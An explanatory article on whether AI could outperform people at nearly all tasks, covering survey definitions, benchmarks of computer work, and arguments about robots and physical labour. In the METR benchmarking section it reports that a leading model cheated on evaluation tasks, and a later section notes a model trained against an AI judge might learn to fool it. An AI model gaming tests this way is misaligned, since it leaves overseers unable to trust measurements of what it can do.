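# Whether AI could outperform humans at nearly all tasks, including physical work

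## What outperforming humans at nearly all tasks would mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things for which people use their minds, such as reading, planning and recognising objects. For most of the field's history, its systems beat people only at single tasks, most famously chess. Whether AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks is a question about both work that a person can do on a computer, such as accounting or programming, and physical work, such as cooking, nursing or wiring a house, which an AI system can do only through a robot. General AI, meaning a system that can do, at a competitive cost, the range of cognitive work that people do, would settle the question for computer work but might not settle it for physical work. The answer for both kinds of work also depends on what counts as outperforming, and people who disagree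 about the answer often have different standards in mind.

### Four ways to beat a person

Whether a machine outperforms a person can depend on the measure: quality of the result, speed, cost or reliability. Cost means the cost of each finished job, including the machine, its power and its upkeep. Reliability means how often the job comes out right without anybody stepping in.

In an example with invented figures, a person clears a kitchen after dinner in 20 minutes at $24 an hour, so the job costs $8. A robot takes 90 minutes but costs only $4 an hour to own and run, so its job costs $6. It gets the plates just as clean, so it matches the person on quality and is cheaper but much slower. The slowness hardly matters in a home overnight, but a restaurant that needs its plates back within the hour could not use the robot at all. If the robot also fails one evening in ten, by dropping a glass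 or jamming the dishwasher, and each failure costs $30 in breakage and somebody's time, its average cost rises by $3 to $9 a job, which is more than the person's. These figures don't count the work still left to an owner who must stay within earshot because the robot is unreliable.

The OECD's five-level scale for robotic manipulation, the handling of objects, includes some of these distinctions. Setting a table is a typical task for level 3 and unloading a dishwasher for level 4. A level-4 robot can finish within a tight time limit but is less efficient than a person. Only a level-5 robot matches a skilled human in all four of precision, efficiency, robustness and adaptability. The scale leaves out cost, which can by itself make a person the better choice. The economist Daniel Susskind, in *What will remain for people to do*, gives the example of robots that fold laundry more productively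 than people but cost so much that hiring a cleaner makes more sense.

### Every task, every occupation

The standard definitions come from surveys of AI researchers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in autumn 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which defines high-level machine intelligence as arriving when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The phrase goes back to an earlier survey of 352 machine-learning researchers, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). A second question defined an occupation as fully automatable once unaided machines could do it better and more cheaply than people, and full automation of labour as the point at which this holds for every occupation.

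These definitions are demanding. "Every" allows no exceptions, "unaided" rules out a human supervisor, and the machine must be cheaper than humans as well as better. Neither definition mentions speed or reliability, so each respondent had to judge how far "better" covers them.

The occupation question is about what machines could do, not what employers will have put to use, although secondary accounts disagree on this. Both definitions in the questionnaire include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", and the second adds that it is enough if machines "could be built" to do the work. This contradicts Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), who write in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that full automation of labour "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". For narrower tasks in the same survey, Grace and colleagues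 defined feasible as achievable by one of the best-resourced labs in under a year, if it chose to.

Some respondents may have made the same mistake as RAND. Respondents placed full automation of labour decades later than high-level machine intelligence, although a machine that can do every task ought to be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues do not know why, but they suggest that respondents may have assumed the occupation question was also about adoption, or that thinking first about particular jobs, such as a surgeon's or a truck driver's, may have shifted their expectations. They also suggest that "occupations" may have brought physical manipulation to mind while "tasks" did not. If that is right, some of the researchers who gave a date for "every task" were thinking mainly of desk work.

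### Whole sectors without people

In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, names three intermediate stages that a definition covering every task leaves out. She imagines removing all the people from a sector of the economy and asks what would happen to its output.

If everyone working in farming stopped today, output would fall by 100%. Ploughs, seed drills and combine harvesters would stand idle, and everyone would starve, just as they would have in the Middle Ages. If farming instead kept its people but lost its machines, yields would fall by well over 90%. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other. A sector can therefore depend heavily on machines that cannot run it by themselves.

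To state Cotra's thresholds, let *Y* be a sector's output with people and machines together, *M* its output with machines alone, and *P* its output with people alone.

- Adequacy is the first point at which *M* is greater than zero. The machines can just manage by themselves, though losing the people would still be catastrophic.
- Parity is the first point at which *M* exceeds *P*, so that removing the machines would hurt more than removing the people. People may still be better at many of the subtasks.
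- Supremacy is the first point at which *M* exceeds *Y*. Removing the people would raise output.

Computers have reached supremacy in chess. Someone who wanted to win as many games as possible per dollar would use computers alone, because a human partner can at best approve the moves the computer proposes. Susskind recounts that Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, later promoted "centaur" chess, in which a person and a program team up. For a time, optimists held that such a team would beat any program playing alone, but it is now doubtful that the person adds anything.

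Supremacy across all sectors comes close to high-level machine intelligence, whereas parity is a much weaker condition. AI might reach adequacy without anyone noticing, since, as Cotra points out, nobody would bother to hand AI research over to machines that could barely do it.

### Capability and use

People use AI for far fewer tasks than it could help with. In a study for the AI company Anthropic, reported by Fortune (2026) in March, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory found that language models could in theory help with 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, while observed use of Anthropic's model Claude covered 33%. The second figure excludes rival products, so the true gap is probably smaller. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, also cite evidence that models could complete about half of the tasks open to language models at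 average human quality or better, but that only 11% of S&P 500 companies have integrated AI deeply. These figures show a lag but don't measure its size, because one is a share of tasks and the other a share of companies.

Some of the lag in replacing people would persist even if machines beat them at everything. Susskind imagines that the footballer Lionel Messi is also the fastest knitter in the world. Messi should still leave the knitting to others, because every hour he spent on it would be an hour away from football. Similarly, as long as machines are scarce, it makes sense to use them where their lead is greatest and leave people the work where it is smallest. Economists call this comparative advantage. It guarantees people some tasks, but not a wage they can live on. The argument no longer applies at the stage Cotra calls supremacy, because by then a person's work is worth less than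 the trouble of dealing with people and the cost of their food. Whether comparative advantage still protects some human work depends largely on how plentiful and cheap the machines become. In the meantime, the fact that a person does a job is weak evidence that no machine could do it better.

### The parts of a robot

An AI system needs only a computer to do accounts, but to clear a kitchen it also needs a robotic body, which has four main parts.

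A robot's sensors include cameras, which show where the plates are, and gauges that measure the angle of each joint. Some robots also have touch or force sensors that measure how hard the fingers press. The controller is the software that turns these readings into commands for the motors, which move the joints. The arm ends in either a gripper, often just two fingers that open and close, or a hand with several jointed fingers. The degrees of freedom of an arm, hand or body are the independent ways it can move. A door hinge has one, and a human arm has seven from shoulder to wrist.

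The parts work in a loop. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) describes this loop for simulated workplaces built to train and test robots. At each step, the controller receives camera images and joint positions and sends back a command, which may be a target position for a joint, a movement of the hand, or an order to open or close the gripper. The motors carry out the command, the scene changes, and the controller receives new readings. The simulation pauses its physics while the controller decides, but in a real kitchen a slipping glass keeps falling, so a controller that chooses well but slowly can still fail.

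The robot's body need not look human. One of Aggarwal and Welleck's simulations is a welding station where one arm holds the torch and another has a gripper, and the same job can also run on a humanoid, a robot with a roughly human shape. The body needs more varied abilities than the word "handling" suggests. Sartor and colleagues list 16 robot capabilities, and cleaning a dirty kitchen requires many of them. Lifting a plate requires grasping, while turning a knife within the fingers to reach its handle requires in-hand manipulation, which demands much finer control. Scrubbing a pan means using a tool with the right force, and wringing out a dishcloth means handling an object with no fixed shape. The robot must also find its way around the room and work out which leftovers to keep.

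### How much paid work is physical

In the United States, activities that require physical as well as cognitive abilities take up about 35% of working hours, according to McKinsey Global Institute's *Agents, robots, and us* (November 2025). These activities fill more than half the working time of about 40% of the workforce, including drivers, construction workers, cooks and healthcare aides.

The research organisation Epoch AI had a language model sort the tasks in a US government database of occupations by whether a person could do them entirely from home, and only 34% qualified. The other two-thirds tie the worker to a place. This is compatible with McKinsey's third, because much in-person work, such as teaching a class or taking an order, involves little physical effort. Epoch AI also counted tasks, while McKinsey counted hours. The unit makes a large difference, since only 13% of occupations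 in Epoch AI's data have five top tasks that can all be done remotely. McKinsey's third is the better guide to how much work needs a robot, while Epoch AI's figures suggest that software alone could take over few whole occupations.

The physical third of work hours has also been harder to automate. This fits Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is easy for people is often hard for machines, and vice versa. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) applies the paradox to the labour market. McKinsey Global Institute estimated that the technology of late 2025, including laboratory demonstrations, could in principle do non-physical work filling 44% of all US work hours and physical work filling 13%. That is roughly two-thirds of the non-physical hours and a little over a third of the physical ones. These figures are for technical potential, and McKinsey expects that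 adoption may take decades.

### What "nearly" leaves out

Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore aspects of work "for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", and gave the example of being accepted as a jury member. A machine might weigh the evidence better than any juror and still not be accepted on a jury. The exception applies to aspects of a job, so it does not exempt whole occupations. A patient may value a nurse's company because the nurse is human, but being human gives the nurse no intrinsic advantage in lifting the patient or counting out pills.

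Susskind divides the reasons for wanting a human to do a task into preferences and moral reasons. People may prefer a human for aesthetic reasons, as with a hand-made chair. They may care about achievement, which is why they watch human sprinters and would care less for a race between robots. Or they may want empathy from someone who can feel their distress as well as recognise it. The moral reasons apply to tasks people think a human ought to do, such as passing sentence in court, because only a human can exercise moral judgement or answer for the result. Elected office is another example, since voters choose somebody to answer to them.

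The size of this class is disputed. *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, summarises a study in which Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 US adults about occupations drawn from a list of 940. Respondents supported automating 30% of the occupations with AI as it stood in 2025, and 58% when they imagined AI that did the job better and at lower cost. Resistance to automating clergy, childcare workers and therapists did not weaken at all. Friis and Riley call the occupations that are off limits on principle a small subset, yet 42% of occupations lacked support even in the favourable case. That case was also hypothetical, and people may choose differently when a real system is available at a much lower price.

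Susskind expects the class of tasks that people want humans to do to shrink. Shoppers once dealt with a friendly cashier and now use automated checkouts, which suggests that most of them just wanted to pay. If a machine's diagnoses became sufficiently better than a doctor's, few people would still insist on a human, and tastes could even shift towards machine-made things. He thinks only a moral objection that gives no weight to results would last indefinitely, and that very capable machines would make even that objection hard to maintain.

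For physical work, the exception is probably narrow. Cotra limits her claim about supremacy in the physical world to goals such as mining ore or sending something into space, which one could explain to an alien who could then judge whether they had been achieved. Cleaning a kitchen meets that condition, because the plates are equally clean whoever washes them. Sitting with a dying person fails it if that person wants another human there.

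## How far AI has overtaken people at computer work

AI has overtaken people at some kinds of computer work and still fails most of the time at others. Most of these systems are built on large language models, which are neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of text. Agents are language models that can use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a job in many steps. In late 2026 the best agents complete nearly every task in some standard programming tests, but a client paying for freelance work would accept less than half of what they deliver.

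### Mathematics and software

AI's lead is clearest where a computer can check the answer. Before its release in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language strict enough for a program to verify every step. Andrew Wiles's proof, from the 1990s, runs to more than 100 pages and rests on much earlier mathematics, so no group of people could have formalised it in 30 hours. In *The Looming Labor Cliff*, Hinchcliffe (2026) says about 1,000 agents were involved and cautions that formalising a known proof is different from discovering a new one. But the same model also solved two open problems in the physics of black holes.

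In programming, automatic tests can show whether code works. Three models score above 99% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a set of long tasks from public software projects, according to the leaderboard of Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI. Scores this close to 100% cannot show how much harder a task the models could manage. METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI capabilities and risks, therefore measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for the software tasks that the model completes about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR researcher, puts the longest time horizon at the start of 2026 at about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. When the post was written, forecasts made that January already looked much too conservative.

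By June METR could no longer give a firm figure for a leading model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheated on the tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR excludes those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76*, METR caught this model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment. The test was also short of hard tasks, as METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had acknowledged in January. Only 5 of the test's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. Even the lowest of the three figures is more than twice the record from the start of the year, though METR considers none of them robust.

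### Written tasks from ordinary jobs

Most office work has no automatic check, so someone who knows the job has to judge it. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from MIT FutureTech, is the largest study so far to use such judges. It started from nearly 19,000 tasks in O\*NET, a US government database of occupations, and used a language model to pick out those where AI might cut the time needed by at least 10%. About 63% qualified. A newer model then wrote short examples of these tasks, each with all the information needed to do it.

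For each example, five language models from a pool of 41 each wrote an answer of at most 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation, who did not know that AI had written the answers, rated them from 1 to 9 by how a manager would receive them. The results cover 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings.

A score of 7 means the answer meets the minimum requirements and the manager could use it as it stands, which Mertens and colleagues call minimally sufficient quality. An 8 matches the work of an average employee and a 9 exceeds it. Across all the models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9.

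Success fell only slowly as tasks got longer. If *T* is the time in minutes that a person would need, the fitted chance of an answer scoring at least 7 is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(1.02 − 0.27 log₁₀ *T*)).

This gives a success rate of about 68% for a ten-minute task, 62% for a 100-minute task and 55% for a 1,000-minute task, which is roughly two working days. Newer models did better at both short and long tasks. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks of an hour and a half rose from about 60% to above 70%. If that pace continues, Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88–97% by 2030, depending on the length of the task. They regard this as an upper bound, since growth in computing power may slow.

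The projection is for minimally sufficient quality, which is a low standard for replacing a worker and doesn't show that AI would outperform one. For work better than an average employee's, the projection is 78–91%. An employer also can't tell from a success rate which answers are bad, so if 30% of them need correction, someone competent still has to read them all.

The study also leaves out most of the work around a written answer, such as opening files, using specialised software and discussing the task with colleagues. Its highest success rate, 69%, is for installation, maintenance and repair, but only because the study excludes the physical part of those jobs, including the repairs themselves.

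### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025) tests AI on whole projects instead of written answers. Its 240 projects come from freelancers on Upwork and include architectural plans, animated advertisements, data analysis and web apps. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, an agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Three trained evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether it satisfies the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept it. This standard is much higher than minimal sufficiency, but an agent can meet it by matching the freelancer.

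The best agent of October 2025 succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Many failures were crude, such as childlike drawings, truncated videos and houses whose design changed from one view to the next. The record later rose to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5, then to 21.3% with Claude Opus 5.5. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

Some of the rise comes from a better set-up for the agents. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the newer set-up, which gives each agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50 to $150 a project, compared with $30 in the first round. A second agent also plays a demanding client and sends work back for revision, which helps because agents tend to overrate their own output. These gains fairly count as part of what AI can do, since an employer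 could make the same changes, but the rise in scores overstates how much the models themselves improved.

Examples from mid-2026 show that AI work can look professional and still fail. Fable 5 redesigned an engagement ring far better than earlier models had, but up close the prongs were crudely rounded. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture, but the picture came from an image generator instead of showing the actual 3D model, which was malformed.

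The index leaves out projects that involve direct contact with the client, and its set of projects stays fixed while the market changes. *Work at the Frontier*, OpenAI's November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance work is shifting and that projects involving AI have larger budgets and more hours.

### Work in specialist software

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of professions. More than 250 experts helped to build this test of 1,490 tasks in 55 fields. Many of the tasks come from projects that had taken the experts days or weeks. An agent works on a virtual computer with the software that the profession uses, and scripts then score the result, often in two stages. For a program that steers a cutting machine, for example, the script first checks whether the tool would collide with anything. If it would, the program scores zero.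 Otherwise, the script measures how accurate the finished surface would be.

The best agent, running GPT-5.5, fully passed 24% of the public tasks in June 2026. It passed 38% of the easiest group and none of the hardest. A few other agents each passed one of the 38 tasks in the hardest group. These scores predate the models that scored above 20% on the Remote Labor Index, so they probably understate what agents could do by the end of the year.

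Sun and colleagues classified one agent's failures and found that about three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. The agents often lacked a specialist's knowledge of how to do the job and wrote improvised scripts instead of using the intended program.

### Why the scores disagree

The same model can look almost ready to replace people or far from it, depending on the test. The table compares four models, with a dash where there is no comparable score. The programming score for Opus 4.8 comes from *XYEval* (2026), a study of how agents respond to bad advice.

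| Model | Programming | Agents' Last Exam | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% (Terminal-Bench) | 24.0% | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90% (SWE-bench Verified) | 15.8% | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 22.0% | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99% (SWE-Bench Pro V2) | – | 17.9% |

Much of the disagreement comes from how studies define success. In the MIT study, 60% of the AI answers were usable, but only 27% were better than an average worker's. Counting partial credit also raises scores. On the easiest tasks of Agents' Last Exam, the leading agent earned 65% of the available credit but completed only 38% of the tasks.

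AI's results also depend on the kind of work. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 are about level on Agents' Last Exam, but Fable 5 is far ahead on the Remote Labor Index, which includes a lot of visual design. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* likewise attributes the gap between scores on the index and on OpenAI's own test of professional work to the content and context of the tasks. Brand and Burnham (2026) add in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in both tests are so well defined and self-contained that even high scores would not show that AI could take over a whole profession. No single percentage therefore measures how much computer work AI can do. A test of complete projects is a better guide to whether AI could replace a freelancer, while the MIT study is more informative about the small written tasks that fill much of an office day.

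### The case that the rest will follow

The best evidence that AI will overtake people at the remaining computer work is that it is improving at nearly all of it. Mertens and colleagues contrast a "crashing wave", in which AI quickly goes from failure to success on a narrow group of tasks, with a "rising tide", in which it improves gradually at almost everything. Their data fit the rising tide, with gains of 8 to 10 percentage points a year. The Remote Labor Index rose by almost 39 points in 13 months, which looks more like a crashing wave. If either pattern continued, there would be few computer tasks that people do better than AI.

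AI is also getting cheaper, though the total cost is falling more slowly than list prices. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports a price of $40 per million output tokens, down from $50 for the previous version. But a model that thinks for longer uses more tokens. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O’Shei, 2026) cites measurements in which Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on a set of standard tests.

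Whether AI is expensive for this work depends on how often it succeeds. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 on every project in the Remote Labor Index, each accepted project would have cost about $950, more than the $633 freelancers charged on average. At Fable 5.2's 41.3% success rate, the same budget would bring the cost down to about $363, so a higher success rate can save more than a lower price per token. These figures are upper limits because many projects did not use the whole budget, but they leave out the cost of checking which work is acceptable.

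Progress could also speed up because AI helps develop AI. If each generation of models shortens the work of building the next, projections from past trends will underestimate progress. Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) links to METR's assessment of this acceleration at Anthropic, published days before the release of Fable 5.2. Anthropic's engineers had used Fable 5.2 for software migrations they could not otherwise have done. Much AI research consists of programming and experiments with measurable results, which AI already does best, so AI may advance in this research well before it can do all other office work.

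### What could hold AI back

Sceptics point out that AI learns poorly on the job. An employee is usually more useful after six months than on the first day, having learned how the firm works and what the boss dislikes. A language model's internal settings normally stay fixed after training, so it can carry lessons from one job to the next only as notes that it rereads. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 took first place in 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently agents learn unfamiliar interactive environments. That is progress in learning within a session, which is different from building up skill over months. Agents' Last Exam and the Remote Labor Index don't measure this longer-term learning because every project starts afresh, so the sceptics' objection remains largely untested. Sun and colleagues left long-term memory out of the agent they built because single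 tasks do not need it.

Another difficulty is missing context, the background knowledge that a client or manager never writes down. Epoch AI's staff tested agents on their own regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and made the agents gather the context themselves. In an earlier trial in February, on one researcher's tasks, agents had failed every task. By October, the two best models met 65% of the scoring criteria on a broader set of tasks (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

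Agents also too readily accept misleading advice that a good colleague would question. When *XYEval* added misleading suggestions to programming requests, the success rate of Opus 4.8 fell from 90% to 75.5%, and that of GPT-5.5 from 80.5% to 64%. On a Scale Labs test of whether agents notice gaps in their information and ask about them, the best model scores about 80%. Missing context is therefore a weakness, but agents can partly overcome it by asking about it, and employers can reduce it by giving them access to more of the firm's records.

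Some goals are hard to score, which matters for training as well as testing. Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the good ones are rewarded with a high score. A computer can easily score a proof or a program, but a floor plan needs an expert. The Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge on the Remote Labor Index, and it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. Judging such work requires opening the files in the right programs and inspecting them, and the judge was weak at the same skills as the agents. A model trained against this judge might learn to fool it. AI may improve more slowly at hard-to-score work than at mathematics, but it has improved. Human evaluators accepted far more of the agents' work in 2026 than in 2025, and much of it was design and animation that no script can score.

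The last objection is that errors accumulate over long projects. If each step of a job has a 99% chance of success and any error is fatal, a job of 100 steps succeeds only 37% of the time. AI's success rate does fall steeply on METR's longer programming tasks. According to Mertens and colleagues, making a task ten times longer lowers the log-odds of success by 1.08 in METR's data, four times as much as in their own. A 60% success rate would fall to about 34% at METR's rate of decline and 53% at theirs. They tested whether METR's very short tasks or errors in their own time estimates could explain the difference, and neither came close to doing so. They think the kind of work is a more likely explanation. On the Remote Labor Index, agents do no worse on projects that took people longer.

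An error ruins a task only if nobody catches it. The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem required an enormous number of correct steps, but a program checked each one, so the agents could correct their mistakes as they went. A year-long project to turn round a failing product has no such check, and a bad decision may not show for months. The Remote Labor Index excludes work whose results take a long time to judge, and 99% of the tasks in the MIT study take a person five days or less.

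## Whether skill at computer work carries over to physical work

AI's progress at computer work could lead to capable robots in at least three ways. An AI could control a robot directly, much as a person does by remote control. It could engineer better software and bodies for robots. Or it could learn so quickly that physical skills take it little more effort than other skills. These arguments rest on different premises, so evidence against one may not weaken the others.

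### The operator route

Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, argues for the operator route in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). As numbered premises, the argument runs:

1. A machine can do skilled physical work if whoever controls it is competent.
2. Doing every remote job requires real-time control, spatial reasoning, physical prediction and continual learning.
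3. Operating a robot requires those same skills.
4. Therefore, an AI that can do every remote job can also operate a robot.

Premise 1 draws on experience with teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot remotely. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later began using them to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, says in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) that the hardware of current robots is "incredibly capable" with a human brain in control.

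Premise 2 is weaker. Binder gives mechanical engineering and animation as examples of remote work that needs these skills, but neither job requires reacting in real time. An animator can spend an hour on one second of movement, and an engineer can take days to design an object. Teleoperating a robot is also a remote job, since the operator sits at a screen. If "every remote job" includes teleoperation, the conclusion is true almost by definition. If it covers only ordinary office jobs, an AI might do them all and still react too slowly to run a kitchen.

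Human operators also have a lifetime of experience handling objects. Their success is good evidence that a robot's body can do the task, but weak evidence that an AI trained mostly on text could take their place.

A fair test would give an AI and a trained person the same robot, cameras and controls. If the person succeeded and an AI that could do nearly all remote work kept failing, the operator route would be wrong. If the person failed too, premise 1 would be false for that task because of the robot's body. Nobody can run this test decisively yet, because no AI can do nearly all remote work. Binder, for example, reports failing to automate his own job.

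### The engineer route

Someone who builds a machine for serving tennis balls need not be able to play tennis. Similarly, an AI might produce capable robots without being any good at steering them:

1. Improving robots is technical work, made up of programming, control theory (the mathematics of steering a moving system by feedback), mechanical design and testing.
2. An AI that masters technical work in general can master these subjects too.
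3. Known physics and available materials are enough to make whatever robots still lack.
4. The physical testing takes an affordable amount of time and money.
5. Therefore, such an AI can build the software and machinery that physical work requires.

This route requires less of AI than the operator route. AI would not need to react quickly, and the route could succeed while AI was still poor at much other office work, since programming is already one of the things AI does best.

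The recent history of walking robots supports premise 1. Engineers used to coordinate each movement with algorithms based on simplified physics, for example by treating a leg as an upside-down pendulum. According to Quanta Magazine, they now use reinforcement learning to train a neural network over many simulated attempts, and the network then controls the real robot. The engineers write the simulation and the reward instead of specifying how to walk, and an AI that programs well could plausibly do the same.

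That advance also depended on better motors. Sangbae Kim of MIT recalls that people had tried reinforcement learning before, but robots with conventional motors broke when they made mistakes. Kim's electric motors, which yield under impact, made the method practical. An AI working as an engineer would therefore need a workshop as well as a computer, and however fast it thought, parts would still take time to make and would still wear out.

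Binder considers the necessary machinery "relatively straightforward" to build, partly because engineers can also change the task. Factory work requires dexterity because people designed it for workers with hands. A robot's drill needs no grip or trigger if it is bolted onto the arm. This argument is stronger for a new factory than for an old house, where the taps, drawers and light switches are already in place.

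The engineer route would look doubtful if capable AI engineers worked on robots for years and the robots improved no faster than before, since that would suggest that a shortage of engineering skill had not been holding robots back. An early result from Amazon is modest. Shao (2026), in *‘I do want a robot to lift my dad’*, reports that the company gave an AI system its records of how its warehouse robots move, and that six months of work produced a coordination algorithm "10% better" than the old one. Amazon had been coordinating robots for 15 years, so there may have been little left to gain, and directing traffic in a warehouse is a poor test of whether AI can give robots new skills.

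### The fast-learner route

Ajeya Cotra's argument, in the post on Planned Obsolescence that defines adequacy, parity and supremacy, begins with AI research:

1. AI will take over AI research, which will greatly speed up AI progress.
2. The resulting systems will learn new skills with "orders of magnitude less data" than current ones need.
3. This will hold for physical skills, including operating robots, mining and making computer chips.
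4. Therefore, what remains is mainly to put AI to work in enough places and to build enough machines for it to control.

If a robot needed 10,000 recorded demonstrations to learn to load a dishwasher, a reduction of two orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100, would leave 100 demonstrations, which one person could record in a few days. A shortage of robot data would then matter far less.

People often pick up an unfamiliar physical task in a few tries, which shows that premise 3 is at least possible. Premise 2 is a forecast, and automated research might not find a method as good as the brain's. The natural test is to track, over several years, how much robot data a new task requires. If that amount stayed flat while AI took over more of AI research, the argument would fail. If data needs fell for programming and video games but not for robots, the fault would lie in premise 3. Cotra accepts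 a test of this kind. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, her debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, she says that stagnation in general-purpose robotics over the next couple of years would make her push back her forecasts for robots.

A sceptic has to show that all three routes are blocked, but a single obstacle might block them all. If robots can learn some skills only through long practice in the real world, operators, engineers and fast learners would all have to wait for that practice.

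### Moravec's paradox

The best-known reason to doubt that skill at computer work carries over to physical work comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *Mind Children* (1988), he wrote that it is comparatively easy to get computers to perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to get them to see and move about as well as a one-year-old. The pattern was still visible in December 2026. A few weeks after Anthropic reported the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) treated the folding of a single towel as news.

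Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. The parts of the brain that handle sensing and movement encode a billion years of experience in surviving, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People are "so good that we make the difficult look easy" at seeing and moving, and reasoning seems hard because they are still bad at it. *Ripples and Puddles* (Moravec, 2000) compares calculation to making ripples on a deep, turbulent pool, which a person must first calm by intense concentration, whereas a machine can use a shallow pan.

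How long ago a skill evolved doesn't by itself predict how hard it is for machines to reproduce. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, points out that basic communication is an old skill, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He proposes that a skill is hard to reproduce if it is old and being better at it greatly improved survival or reproduction. Vision and movement meet both conditions. He suggests they look easy because people judge difficulty by how much individuals differ, and nearly everyone sees and walks similarly well.

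Erdil also argues that the genome is too small to store the skills themselves. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, which would fill 100 terabytes at one byte each. He puts the human genome at around 400 megabytes, or 250,000 times less. Genes can therefore specify the brain's layout, its way of learning and some instincts, but the strength of each connection has to come from experience. This suggests that the human advantage lies more in an efficient learning method than in stored skills that machines would have to copy. On the fast-learner route, AI research is expected to find such a method. Erdil still expects the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons to take longer to automate than software engineering or the abstract parts of research.

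### Skills that nobody can write down

The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. Most cyclists, for example, can't state the rules by which they keep their balance. The economist David Autor named this Polanyi's paradox in 2014. He used it to explain why computers had replaced bookkeeping sooner than cleaning, since a programmer cannot code a rule that nobody can state. Moravec made a similar point in a reply to critics on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, where he wrote that the founders of AI had made a giant mistake by "skimming off the conscious surface of human thought".

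Machine learning removes part of the problem, because a neural network can learn from examples without any stated rule. Recognising a face was a standard case of tacit skill, and networks learned it from labelled pictures. But the examples have to contain the skill. Text contains mostly what people have managed to put into words, and even a video of someone opening a jar doesn't show how hard the fingers squeeze. Scott Kuindersma, formerly of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, told Quanta Magazine that video and human demonstrations lack many of the signals a robot would need to control force intelligently.

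Polanyi's point therefore matters most for the operator route, at least for an AI that has learned mainly from text and pictures. It matters less for the engineer route, because a controller can learn a tacit skill by practising, as the walking robots did.

Tacit knowledge also exists in whole industries. Lee imagines that everyone who works in chip manufacturing disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of specialists know which settings keep a particular machine from failing. Cotra gives two answers (Cotra and Lee). First, companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this knowledge while the specialists are still there. Second, a sufficiently general AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. The second answer assumes the fast learning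 that is in dispute, so the first is stronger, but it depends on somebody training AI for each of a very large number of jobs.

### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who left Meta to start a company, doubts that the methods behind language models can work for robots. At Davos in January 2026, he said that no company building humanoids "has any idea how to make those robots smart enough to be useful". Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026) gives his reasoning. Text comes in separate units that already carry meaning, so predicting the next one is manageable. Camera images are continuous, noisy and full of unpredictable detail. If a camera pans across an audience, for example, no model can work out what the next face will look like. A model that has to predict every pixel will either produce a blur or invent something that looks good but gets the physics wrong.

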